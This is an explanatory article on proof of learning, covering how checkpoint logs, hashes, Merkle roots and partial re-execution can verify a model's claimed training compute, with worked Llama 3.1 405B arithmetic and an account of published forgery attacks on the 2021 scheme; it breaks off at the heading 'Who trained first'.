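# Proof of Learning: Verifying That a Model Was Trained With a Claimed Amount of Computation

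## What a claim about training compute says and what checking it requires

Proof of learning is evidence that a training run took place and used the claimed amount of computation, in a form that someone who does not trust the trainer can check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues coined the term in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a scheme in which the trainer logs the run and a checker repeats parts of it. The party that claims to have done the training is called the prover, and may be a developer or a worker paid to train for someone else. The party that checks the claim is called the verifier.

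Most claims about training compute have rested on the developer's reputation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observed that customers and regulators assume well-known companies would not lie about how they trained their models. That assumption gets weaker as more companies learn to build models, and states that distrust one another have little reason to make it. Some laws and proposals also impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, which gives a developer near the threshold a motive to misstate the number.

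### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but it is a good running example because Meta published details of its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The weights start out as random numbers, and training changes them in steps. In each step the computer takes a batch of examples from the training data. For a language model these are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and the computer scores the predictions with a single number, the loss, which is high when they are poor. It then works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves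 every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. As a formula,

W_i = W_{i−1} − η ∇L(W_{i−1})

Here W_{i−1} is all the weights before step i, and W_i is the weights after it. L is the average loss over the batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far the weights move. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batch is chosen at random.

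Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so nobody can compute step 1,000 without the result of step 999. But the starting weights, the batch and the settings determine a step's outcome, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so anyone who has them can repeat the step and compare the results.

Meta used AdamW, a refinement of this rule that also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. A useful record has to include those averages along with the weights, as Shavit (2023) notes for optimizers of this family in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Batch size began at 4 million tokens and grew to 16 million, and the learning rate followed a schedule of 1.2 million steps.

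During training, Meta saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at one point in the run, to limit the work lost when the run stopped. In one 54-day period it stopped 466 times, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A verifier can use the same checkpoints to divide the run into segments. Each segment consists of the steps between two successive checkpoints, so its beginning and end are both recorded. With a checkpoint every 200 steps (a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic), 1.2 million steps make 6,000 segments.

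### Counting the work

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. For networks of this kind there is a standard estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP, and computing the gradient takes about 4 more. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

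Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for any one token, so for these models N counts only the active weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts them this way in its comparison of open models. The same comparison shows why a verifier cannot work out training compute from the finished model alone. It lists three models with 8 billion weights each, trained on 1 trillion, 15 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, and the compute estimates range from 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The three model files would be about the same size, so a verifier could count N but would have to rely on the developer's statement for D.

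The formula for C estimates only the operations that the training algorithm requires. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) call these model FLOP and distinguish them from hardware operations, which are all the operations the chips execute, including repeated and wasted work. An inspector's electricity meter responds to hardware operations. The machine's capacity, meaning the operations its chips could have executed if they had never waited, is larger than either.

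An honest developer and an honest inspector can differ by more than a factor of two about Llama's training compute if one counts model FLOP and the other multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time they ran. Meta reports that 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) each sustained about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, 41% of their peak. At that rate the whole run takes about 67 days, in which the same chips could in principle have performed about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

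A claim about training compute must also specify which training it covers. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 covers the main training of the flagship model. It excludes the smaller models that Meta trained to choose the flagship's size and the later training that taught the model to follow instructions. These exclusions matter little in a magazine article, but a legal limit has to specify which training counts.

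### Four different claims

Suppose Meta wanted to convince a sceptic of something about this run. It could make at least four claims:

- Training took at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- This particular run, with this data and these settings, produced these weights.
- The run used no more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Meta carried out no other large run in the same period.

The literature on verification mostly treats "verifying training compute" as several separate problems, though people often speak of it as one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads and proof of learning as separate unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes between the quantity of compute, the training data and "negative claims", meaning claims that something did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on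 AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of computing were as declared and checking that there were no undeclared ones.

If a verifier has established that a training run produced a model's weights, they can calculate a minimum for the compute used from the N and D in the run's record. However, a company could prove that it spent 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without showing that any of it went into training that model.

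A ceiling on training compute is much harder to establish than a floor. To establish a floor, the prover produces evidence of work that happened. To establish a ceiling, it must also rule out work that the record omits, such as earlier training already contained in the weights with which the recorded run began. A record of only the last 10% of a run can be perfectly accurate, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the total.

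The claim that no other large run took place covers more than any single model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two ways to support it for a given set of chips. One is to show that the chips are incapable of a large run, and the other is to show what they were doing instead for enough of their time. Shavit's proposal takes the second approach, proving which runs took place as part of proving that no forbidden run did. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the developer accounts for every job in its data centres, and the computation used by those jobs must add up to what the data centres could have performed.

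That sum is accurate only if its entries are. Kimpson and colleagues estimate how much hidden work a power meter could miss, but they assume that the declared work really ran, and they leave the checking of that assumption to re-execution, proof of learning and related methods. Proof of learning checks only the declared run, so enforcing a limit also requires a way to detect hidden work.

### Which way the prover wants to lie

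Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the scheme in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* for two settings in which a cheat might claim credit for training it did not do. The first is a dispute over ownership, in which the real owner of a stolen model must show that it did the training. They compare this to owning a car, which belongs to whoever spent the money on it, as a model belongs to whoever spent the computation. The second is outsourced training, in which a customer hands batches to workers it does not know and wants to be sure that they did the training steps.

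A developer under a compute limit has the opposite interest, which is to make a large run look small or a forbidden run look permitted. The amount it is willing to spend on the deception also differs.

| Setting | What the liar wants the verifier to believe | What the liar will spend |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership dispute | It did training that someone else did | Less than the training cost |
| Paid training work | It did steps that it skipped | Less than the skipped steps cost |
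| Limit on a single run | The run was smaller, or used other data | Possibly more than the run itself |
| Account of all chips | Permitted jobs used more than they did | Whatever the hidden run is worth |

The last column matters most. A spoof is a record that passes the check although the prover did less work than it claims. Jia and colleagues count a spoof as dishonest only if making it takes less computation than the prover used to make the genuine record. This is sensible for their purposes, because a worker who needs as much computation to fake a day's training as to do it may as well do it. A scheme is therefore good enough for them if faking the training takes more computation than doing it.

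This protection fails when the liar isn't trying to save money. Shavit points out that a developer might pay double the cost of a forbidden run if the extra money bought a convincing false record. The developer also knows more than the thief that Jia and colleagues consider, who has the final weights, the training data and the settings, but not the random choices made during training. A developer that lies about its own run knows those choices too.

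Shavit therefore describes a checking protocol by two quantities: how long the verifier needs, and how long a forger would need to get a false record accepted. In an ownership dispute, the forger's time only has to exceed the time training takes. There is no natural threshold when the forger is a state that wants a forbidden model, and Shavit's stated aim is only to make the forger's time as long as possible. Choi and colleagues draw the same distinction for their own problem, proving which data went into a model. A protocol that solves this problem must hold against any adversary with feasible computing power, so it would also settle ownership disputes, but a protocol that settles ownership disputes would not necessarily prove which data was used.

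Shavit assumes a "covert" adversary, one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. This favours the regulator, because a check that is likely but not certain to catch cheating may be enough to deter a company that expects to do business next year or a government that values a treaty.

Regulated developers, like owners, sometimes have a reason to overstate compute, as the bottom row of the table shows. A developer that must account for all of its chips gains by exaggerating its harmless jobs, because it can use every FLOP falsely attributed to them for something else. The same company may want to understate one run and overstate another, so a regulator cannot rely on a scheme that guards against only one direction.

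### Fixing a record so that it cannot change

Whatever the claim, the verifier needs to know that the prover is not rewriting the record in response to questions. The standard tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, but changing even one digit of one weight gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair for the functions in current use.

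This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short published value that fixes data without revealing it. The prover publishes the hash now and hands over the data later. The verifier then hashes the data and checks that the result matches the published hash. If the data might be easy to guess, the prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing, so that nobody can find the data by hashing likely candidates. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to stop a trainer from claiming afterwards that it had used other training data. Shavit proposes that chips store hashes of the weights they hold, which inspectors could later check against the developer's account.

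A Merkle root lets the prover commit to every checkpoint in a long run and later reveal one without handing over the rest. With a single hash over the entire record, the prover would have to hand over all of it to show any part. To compute the root, the prover hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. With about 6,000 checkpoints, this takes 13 rounds. To show later that a particular checkpoint belongs to the set, the prover supplies that checkpoint and at most 13 other hashes, one for each round, which total at most 416 bytes at 32 bytes each. The verifier uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

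A commitment takes little computation, and a failed check is easy to see because the recomputed value does not match the committed one. But a commitment shows only that the record has not changed since a certain date, and a prover can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one.

### Why training is harder to check than a puzzle

Proof of work, the best-known way to prove that a computer has done computation, also relies on hash functions. In Bitcoin, participants called miners gather transactions into a block and search for a number that, when hashed together with the block, gives a result beginning with enough zeros. The only known method is trial and error. If 40 zero bits were required, a miner would need about a trillion attempts on average, while anyone else could confirm the answer with a single hash. Jia and colleagues trace the idea to Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who wanted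 to make flooding e-mail systems require a lot of computation.

The puzzle is easier to check than to solve because somebody designed it that way, and nobody designed training that way. A finished model's weights contain nothing like a row of zeros to show at a glance that 1.2 million steps went into them. Cryptographic proofs aside, the way to check a step is to do it again, which takes the same amount of computation. Checking all of Llama 3.1 405B's training this way would take another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Choi and colleagues remark that if regulators did this for everyone, a government would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers together.

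Proof of work also establishes only a lower bound on computation. The leading zeros in the hash show that the miner probably made at least a certain number of attempts. They don't show how many other blocks the miner was working on, and Bitcoin doesn't need that information.

### What a random sample can find

The obvious economy is to repeat only some of the steps. The prover commits to its checkpoints, the verifier picks segments at random, and it re-runs those alone. Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is faulty, and that re-running a faulty segment always exposes it. One random check misses with probability 1 − f. All of n independent checks miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

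1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are faulty, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The formula doesn't include the total number of segments, so 300 checks work as well on a run of 60,000 segments as on one of 6,000. Cutting the same run into shorter segments therefore reduces the computation needed for checking, but requires storing more checkpoints.

In the Llama example, checking 300 of the 6,000 segments means repeating 5% of the run, or roughly 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than *UberWeb* estimates for the entire training of Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

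Shavit uses the same reasoning, with chips in place of segments, to calculate how many chips an inspector must examine. The number is n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f), where p is the desired chance of detection and f is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run. On his assumptions, if an owner has 100,000 chips, an inspector would need to sample 771 of them a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

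If only one of the 6,000 segments is faulty, the same 300 checks find it 5% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, a verifier would have to re-run 5,700 different segments, which is nearly the whole training run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few data points, so they concentrate on catching large deviations.

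How much one bad segment matters depends on the claim. It hardly matters if the claim is that training used at least a certain amount of computation. A single faked segment inflates the total by about one part in 6,000, which no customer or court would care about. Overstating the total by 1% requires faking about 1% of the segments, and 300 checks will probably find one of them. If the claim is that the declared data produced the weights, one bad segment may matter a great deal. Late in the Llama run, a 200-step segment covers 3.2 billion tokens, which is enough to include material the developer would rather not declare.

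If the claim sets a ceiling on training compute, or says that no other large run took place, the work that would disprove it may be missing from the record. Every segment the verifier draws can then be genuine. In that case, f is zero in the formula, and re-running all 6,000 segments would not reveal the missing work.

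## Recording a training run and re-running parts of it

In Jia and colleagues' 2021 scheme, the prover saves checkpoints during training and logs everything the verifier needs to repeat the steps between them. The verifier later checks the log by re-execution, which means loading some of the checkpoints, repeating the steps that follow each one, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint in the log. It does not change the training algorithm, so a developer can adopt the scheme by adding logging code.

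A verifier who re-runs a random sample of segments will probably miss a fault confined to a single segment. Jia and colleagues tried to address this by having the verifier re-run the segments in which the weights changed most. How well this works depends on the kind of fault, and the resources it requires depend mainly on how often the prover saves the weights.

### What the prover logs

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A run of E epochs with S steps in each has E × S steps in all, and the prover saves the weights every k steps. The complete log, or training transcript, contains:

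- the weights after every k-th step
- for each step, the positions in the dataset of the examples in that step's batch
- for each step, a hash of those examples, which Jia and colleagues call a signature
- for each step, the settings in force, such as the learning rate, along with the network's architecture and the choice of loss and optimizer

The hashes commit the prover to its data, so it cannot answer the verifier's questions with data invented to fit a false record.

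When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and timestamps it or publishes it in a public ledger. Encryption keeps a rival from copying the log, and the date shows which of two claimants published first.

The prover has to keep the weights themselves. Jia and colleagues considered logging only hashes, which would save a great deal of space, but decided against it because a re-run rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Rounding differences between machines change the last digits, and even a small change produces a completely different hash. From the hashes alone, the verifier could not tell a harmless discrepancy from a forgery.

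### Testing the starting weights

A verifier needs evidence that the starting weights were random, or a record of where they came from. Otherwise, someone could present a stolen model's weights as a random initialization, train the model for a few more steps, and submit an accurate record of those steps.

The usual methods of initialization draw each layer's weights from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The prover has to choose a method from a public list and name it in the log. For each layer the verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers came from a given distribution. For every value x, it compares F_n(x), the fraction of the layer's weights that are no larger than x, with F(x), the fraction that the declared distribution predicts. The test statistic is the largest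 gap between the two:

D = max |F_n(x) − F(x)|

The verifier uses D and the number of weights to calculate a p-value, the probability that random weights would show a gap at least this large. If any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, the record fails.

Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training pictures, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. With the level set at 0.01, ResNet-20 failed the test after 7 steps of training on average, and ResNet-50 after a single step. Neither network was worth stealing at that stage, since ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of pictures correctly and ResNet-50 1.1%, compared with 10% and 1% for guessing.

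The test can also reject honest provers. If each layer is tested at a significance level of 0.01, an honest prover's network with 20 independently initialized layers would fail about 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18. Dividing the significance level by the number of layers, a standard correction that Jia and colleagues mention, lowers the false alarm rate to about 1%.

Many runs fine-tune an existing model, training it further on new data, instead of starting from random weights. The developer must then also supply a proof of learning for the existing model, and for each earlier model it was built from, back to one trained from random weights. The verifier keeps a list of the proofs it has accepted, so it needs to check a popular base model only once.

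To check a claim about computation, the verifier can add up the FLOP of every run in this chain, which a single record would not allow. But a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can complete the chain only if the model's maker published a record.

Longer chains are also less reliable. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of its records' chances of passing. If each honest record passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time and a chain of fifty about 61%. Jia and colleagues list this among the scheme's limitations.

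### Ranking segments by how far the weights moved

Once the starting weights have passed, the verifier calculates the distance between each checkpoint and the next. Within each epoch it ranks the segments by this distance and picks the Q largest. For each of these it checks the hashes of the data, loads the first checkpoint, runs k training steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The segment passes if

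d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

Here W_{t+k} is the recorded weights and W′_{t+k} is the weights the verifier obtained. The distance d could be the square root of the summed squared differences over all weights. The tolerance δ is the largest distance the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the whole record if even one segment exceeds the tolerance or one batch doesn't match its hash.

The largest weight updates are worth checking because they may reveal a forgery. Honest training moves the weights in small steps, since big ones tend to overshoot, but a forger who has the final weights without the path that led to them is likely to leave a jump somewhere. To measure such a jump, Jia and colleagues built records with genuine training on both sides of a single break. The break was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and much larger than any genuine step. Re-running only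 the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it.

With a checkpoint after every step, that check takes 200 re-run steps. A verifier who instead re-ran 200 steps chosen at random from the 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the break. Random sampling gives every segment the same chance of being checked, even though a large jump is visible in the record before anyone re-runs anything.

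Checking the Q largest weight updates can miss a fault that doesn't move the weights unusually far. The rule is also predictable, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a cheat who knows Q may be able to keep a break in the recorded run out of the top Q. They suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, and testing the model's performance at intervals during the run.

More recent experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on the type of fault. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, introduced faults into some steps of fine-tuning runs, then ranked all the steps by how unusual their changes in loss and weights were. In three 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion weights, they quadrupled the learning rate in a total of 15 steps, and the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of them. In three matching runs, they skipped the updates in 15 steps instead, and the top 15% contained only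 1 of them.

Xia and colleagues also measured how ranking the steps affects checking time, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. They chose the number of checks so that the verifier had at least a 90% chance of drawing a spoiled step. Compared with purely random draws, ranking cut the median checking time by 49% when 5 of 100 steps had the wrong learning rate, and by 67% when 10 did. When 5 updates were skipped, ranking raised the time by 38%, because the verifier spent most of its checks in the wrong part of the ranking. These figures overstate how well ranking would work in real use, since Xia and colleagues knew where the faults were when they chose the number of checks. A real verifier knows neither the number of faults nor their kind, which is a good reason to keep some random draws. Xia and colleagues drew about a fifth of their checks at random, and more when there were enough checks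 to cover the whole top of the ranking.

### Why the verifier cannot simply repeat the whole run

Suppose that cost were no object and the verifier repeated all 78,000 steps from the beginning. The result would still be useless as a check, because small rounding errors build up. Jia and colleagues describe a training step with such an error as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η ∇L(W_t) + z_t

where z_t is a small random disturbance from the hardware and its software. Given the weights before the step, z_t is the only thing that is uncertain about the weights after it. Each step adds a fresh disturbance, so the entropy of the run, a measure of how many different paths it could have taken, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of likely paths then grows exponentially.

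That result concerns only the number of paths, so Jia and colleagues also measured how far apart the paths end. They repeated their runs and calculated the distance between the recorded weights and the re-run ones. They divided the largest such distance by the average distance between two models of the same design trained independently, with different starting weights and a different order of data. On this scale, 0 means an exact match and 1 means the re-run is as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

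Re-running the steps of ResNet-20 one at a time, each from its recorded checkpoint, gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of about 0.96. A verifier who repeated the whole run would have rejected an honest record.

Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the whole-run error for ResNet-20 to 0.57. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and for ResNet-50 they didn't reduce the error.

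Checking by segment avoids this build-up of error because each segment starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the error can grow for only k steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a study of auditing for fine-tuning and inference, also found that the error was small throughout but rose with the length of the recomputed segment.

The tolerance has to lie above the error of an honest re-run and below the distance between unrelated models:

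largest honest error < δ < distance between unrelated models

In their blog post on the scheme, Jia and colleagues set the tolerance at about a hundredth of the distance between unrelated models. For ResNet-20, that Euclidean distance was 71.4, so the tolerance would be about 0.7. The error for a single honestly trained step was about 0.07, roughly a tenth of the tolerance.

Longer segments use up that margin. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error for ResNet-20 was lower than the 0.57 for a whole run with the special settings, but a tolerance of 0.01 on the same scale requires far more checkpoints. The verifier must also recalibrate δ for each architecture, dataset, hardware type and checkpoint interval. If δ is too tight, honest provers fail, and if it is too loose, a false record may pass. Jia and colleagues suggest that a law could prescribe both δ and Q.

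### What it costs to store and check the record

Jia and colleagues set two conditions for a useful scheme. Checking must cost no more than training, and forging a record must cost no less:

expected cost of checking ≤ expected cost of training ≤ expected cost of forging

The first condition can be checked by counting steps. The verifier re-runs Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs, for a total of E·Q·k steps, or a fraction Qk/S of the run. The ResNet-20 run has 78,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 13 steps produces 6,000 checkpoints. ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, so at 4 bytes each a checkpoint takes about 1.1 megabytes and the whole set about 6.5 gigabytes. With Q = 1, the verifier re-runs 200 segments of 13 steps, or 2,600 steps, 3.3% of the training.

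Other values of k shift the burden from one party to the other:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps re-run (Q = 1) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
| 13 | 6,000 | 6.5 GB | 2,600 | 3.3% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that many developers save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a record with k = 390 takes no extra storage. But then each epoch is a single segment, and re-running one segment per epoch means re-running everything. For a given Q, halving the prover's storage by saving fewer checkpoints doubles the verifier's computation, because the number of checkpoints multiplied by the number of re-run steps is constant. Saving the weights at half precision is a better way to halve the storage because, according to Jia and colleagues, it adds very little error.

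To rank steps by the size of their movements, the verifier must read every checkpoint, whereas a verifier who picks steps at random can request a few checkpoints and check them against a Merkle root. Xia and colleagues avoid this transfer by having the prover report the size of each movement during training. The verifier checks the report for any step it re-runs. In one of their tests, the record of a step listed a movement of zero, the verifier obtained about 0.085, and the audit failed. However, the verifier won't detect a false report about a step it doesn't re-run, and that report could influence which steps it chooses.

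The verifier must also see training data, which may be private or commercially valuable. The prover can hold the data back until the verifier has chosen its segments and then hand over only the batches they need. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that this reveals as

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

For the example with k = 13 and Q = 1, this comes to 99.9%. The verifier repeats only 3.3% of the steps but sees all but about 57 of the 50,000 pictures, because the run passes over the same pictures 200 times and the verifier sees a different thirtieth of them in each pass. In a run that reads its data only once, E is 1 and the verifier sees only the share it re-runs. Cryptographic methods could let the two parties do the calculation without showing each other their data, but would require still more computation.

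Storage is a serious problem at the scale of a large language model. Each of Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion weights takes 2 bytes at half precision, so the weights in one checkpoint take 810 gigabytes, and 6,000 checkpoints take about 4.9 petabytes. The verifier also needs other data, and a checkpoint in Xia and colleagues' system includes the optimizer's running averages, the run's place in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. AdamW keeps two averages per weight. If each takes 4 bytes, a checkpoint grows to about 4 terabytes and the full record to about 24 petabytes.

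Re-running parts of the training also takes a lot of computation. Repeating 3.3% of the Llama run would take Meta's 16,384 GPUs a little over two days. A regulator with 1,024 similar chips, working at the same efficiency, would need about five weeks.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, estimate that comparing weights at every step would require the 2021 scheme to use more than 140 times as much storage as their method. Their re-runs match the original run exactly, so they can store hashes instead of weights.

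Jia and colleagues supported the second condition, that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training, with an argument and some experiments, but they did not prove it. They considered a forger who works backwards from the final weights. Each backward step requires at least one gradient calculation, so it takes at least as much computation as a forward step. In tests on a small network, it took at least ten times as many calculations. They conjectured that working backwards never takes less computation than training. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only one way to forge a record, and Reuel and colleagues report that later researchers produced false proofs with little computation.

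### Re-execution on language models

The networks in the 2021 experiments were small even for their time. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, while GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. Three later projects applied re-execution to language models, each under somewhat different conditions.

Srivastava and colleagues fully trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on three types of GPU. For each model, they obtained identical weights on all three.

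Xia and colleagues worked with much larger models but much shorter runs. They re-ran 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly on the same type of hardware with the same software. All the steps were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Their main experiments used at most 16,384 tokens per step. At that rate, the 2,100 steps cover about 34 million tokens, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B processed in two steps late in its training.

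In one of their audits, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, which took 363 seconds, and falsified parts of the record. The verifier re-ran 34 steps and took 145 seconds to find a false entry. That is about 40% of the training time, which is a lot for a check that stopped at the first fault. The proportion should be lower in a longer run, because the number of random checks needed hardly grows.

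Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights from scratch and re-ran about 1% of the updates. The trainer's own machines re-run these updates during training, while the weights are still in memory, so the trainer doesn't need to keep a petabyte of checkpoints. The software writes a short fingerprint of the weights to a signed log at every step, and an outsider later checks the log. For the model with 2 billion weights, the system made each step take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

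To get this saving, Liu and Sharma make an additional assumption, that the prover can't alter or imitate a program running on the prover's computer. The verifier relies on this program because it never repeats the training on its own machine. If the assumption holds, re-running 1% of the updates has a 1% chance of catching a single bad update and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 bad updates.

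The overhead measurement used two GPUs and 100 million tokens. Meta's run used about 8,000 times as many GPUs and 156,000 times as many tokens, and trained a model with about 200 times as many weights.

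## What a record that passes the check does not prove

Jia and colleagues claimed in 2021 that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. They based this on an argument about entropy and a conjecture about running training backwards.

The entropy argument compares the two directions. Going forwards, only the small hardware disturbance z makes a step uncertain. Someone going backwards faces the same disturbance and also doesn't know which gradient led to the weights they hold. If H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains about A once B is known, then

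H(W_{t−1} | W_t) = H(z) + H(η∇L | W_t)

Jia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty grows at least as fast when training is traced backwards as when it runs forwards. Over thousands of steps, a thief who has only the final weights has practically no chance of recovering the path the owner's training took.

A thief doesn't need the owner's training path, because any path that passes the check will do. For this case, Jia and colleagues relied on their conjecture that working backwards from the trained model never takes less computation than training. As worded, the conjecture covers only numerical root finding, or solving an equation by successive approximation.

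Neither argument covers a record that passes despite containing false steps. A record is valid if training could have produced every update in it. The verifier tests only whether it can repeat the updates it selects within the tolerance, so some invalid records may pass. Jia and colleagues had only experiments to suggest that producing such a record would take as much computation as training.

### How the claim failed

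In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported false records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than training would. This was possible because the check tolerated larger discrepancies than hardware noise causes.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, including three of the scheme's seven designers, disputed this in a May 2022 blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the forger choose the checkpoint interval, which is the verifier's decision. The forgery had worked on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models, but it failed with a checkpoint every 10 steps. They also noticed that honest re-runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had errors about ten times smaller than in their own,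 and suspected that the same machine had both made and checked the records. They thought the weaknesses were easy to repair, mainly by publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data.

By August they were much less optimistic. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included all seven authors from the 2021 paper, kept the objections about settings but accepted that the 2021 check was not secure. They reported false records that passed with a fraction of the computation Zhang and colleagues' had needed, because neither a fixed tolerance nor a check of the largest updates reliably separates real training from false. Keeping the training data secret, the repair they had favoured in May, would not have stopped these records from passing.

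The dispute over settings therefore affects how much the first result proved. It doesn't rescue the security claim.

### Telling real updates from false ones

Fang and colleagues trace the failure to two requirements of verification: determining whether the updates in a record came from training, and establishing precedence, meaning who trained the model first.

Re-running a training step doesn't reproduce it exactly, so the verifier has to decide how much error to accept. Jia and colleagues assumed that hardware noise follows the same distribution at every step, which would justify a single tolerance for the whole run. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification. The noise depends on the hardware and software, and a tolerance that suits one step may be too loose for another.

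They did prove that a best tolerance exists for each step. Suppose the verifier wants to accept at least a share τ of honest updates. There is a smallest tolerance, δ_min, that achieves this. Suppose it also wants to accept no more than a share λ of false updates. There is a largest tolerance, δ_max, that keeps to this limit. The verifier can have both only if

δ_min(τ) ≤ δ_max(λ)

The proof doesn't show how to calculate either number. For δ_min, the verifier would need to know how honest errors are distributed at that step on that hardware, and for δ_max, it would need to know what kinds of false updates a forger would submit. If δ_min is larger than δ_max, any tolerance will reject too many honest updates or accept too many false ones.

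Calibrating the tolerance on a few test runs is not enough, because a record has to pass many comparisons. In the ResNet-20 example, a verifier who re-runs one segment per epoch makes 200 comparisons and rejects the record if any of them fails. If each honest segment passed 99% of the time, independently of the others, an honest record would pass only about 13% of the time. To raise that to 99%, each segment would have to pass about 99.995% of the time. The verifier would need to know how large the rarest honest errors are, and a few test runs reveal little about them. A generous tolerance makes it less likely that honest provers are rejected, but it also makes forgery easier.

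Fang and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed tolerance with one that depends on the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ is the one the verifier obtains, the segment passes when

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The two updates and their difference form a triangle, and the rule makes the difference its shortest side, so the angle between the updates must be less than 60 degrees. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, one for each weight of ResNet-20, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. In their tests this rule stopped every forgery known at the time, including their own. They don't claim that it is the best rule, or that nobody will find a way around it.

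A verifier who checks only part of the record can miss invalid updates. Fang and colleagues call a subset of updates representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the full record does, so checking such a subset would be as good as checking everything. To find one smaller than the whole record, the verifier would have to know how the validity of one update depends on that of others, which optimization researchers haven't worked out. The 2021 rule is based on the size of each update in isolation, so it can't capture this dependence. Random sampling doesn't produce a representative subset either, but its chance of missing a given number of faults is known.

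### Who trained first

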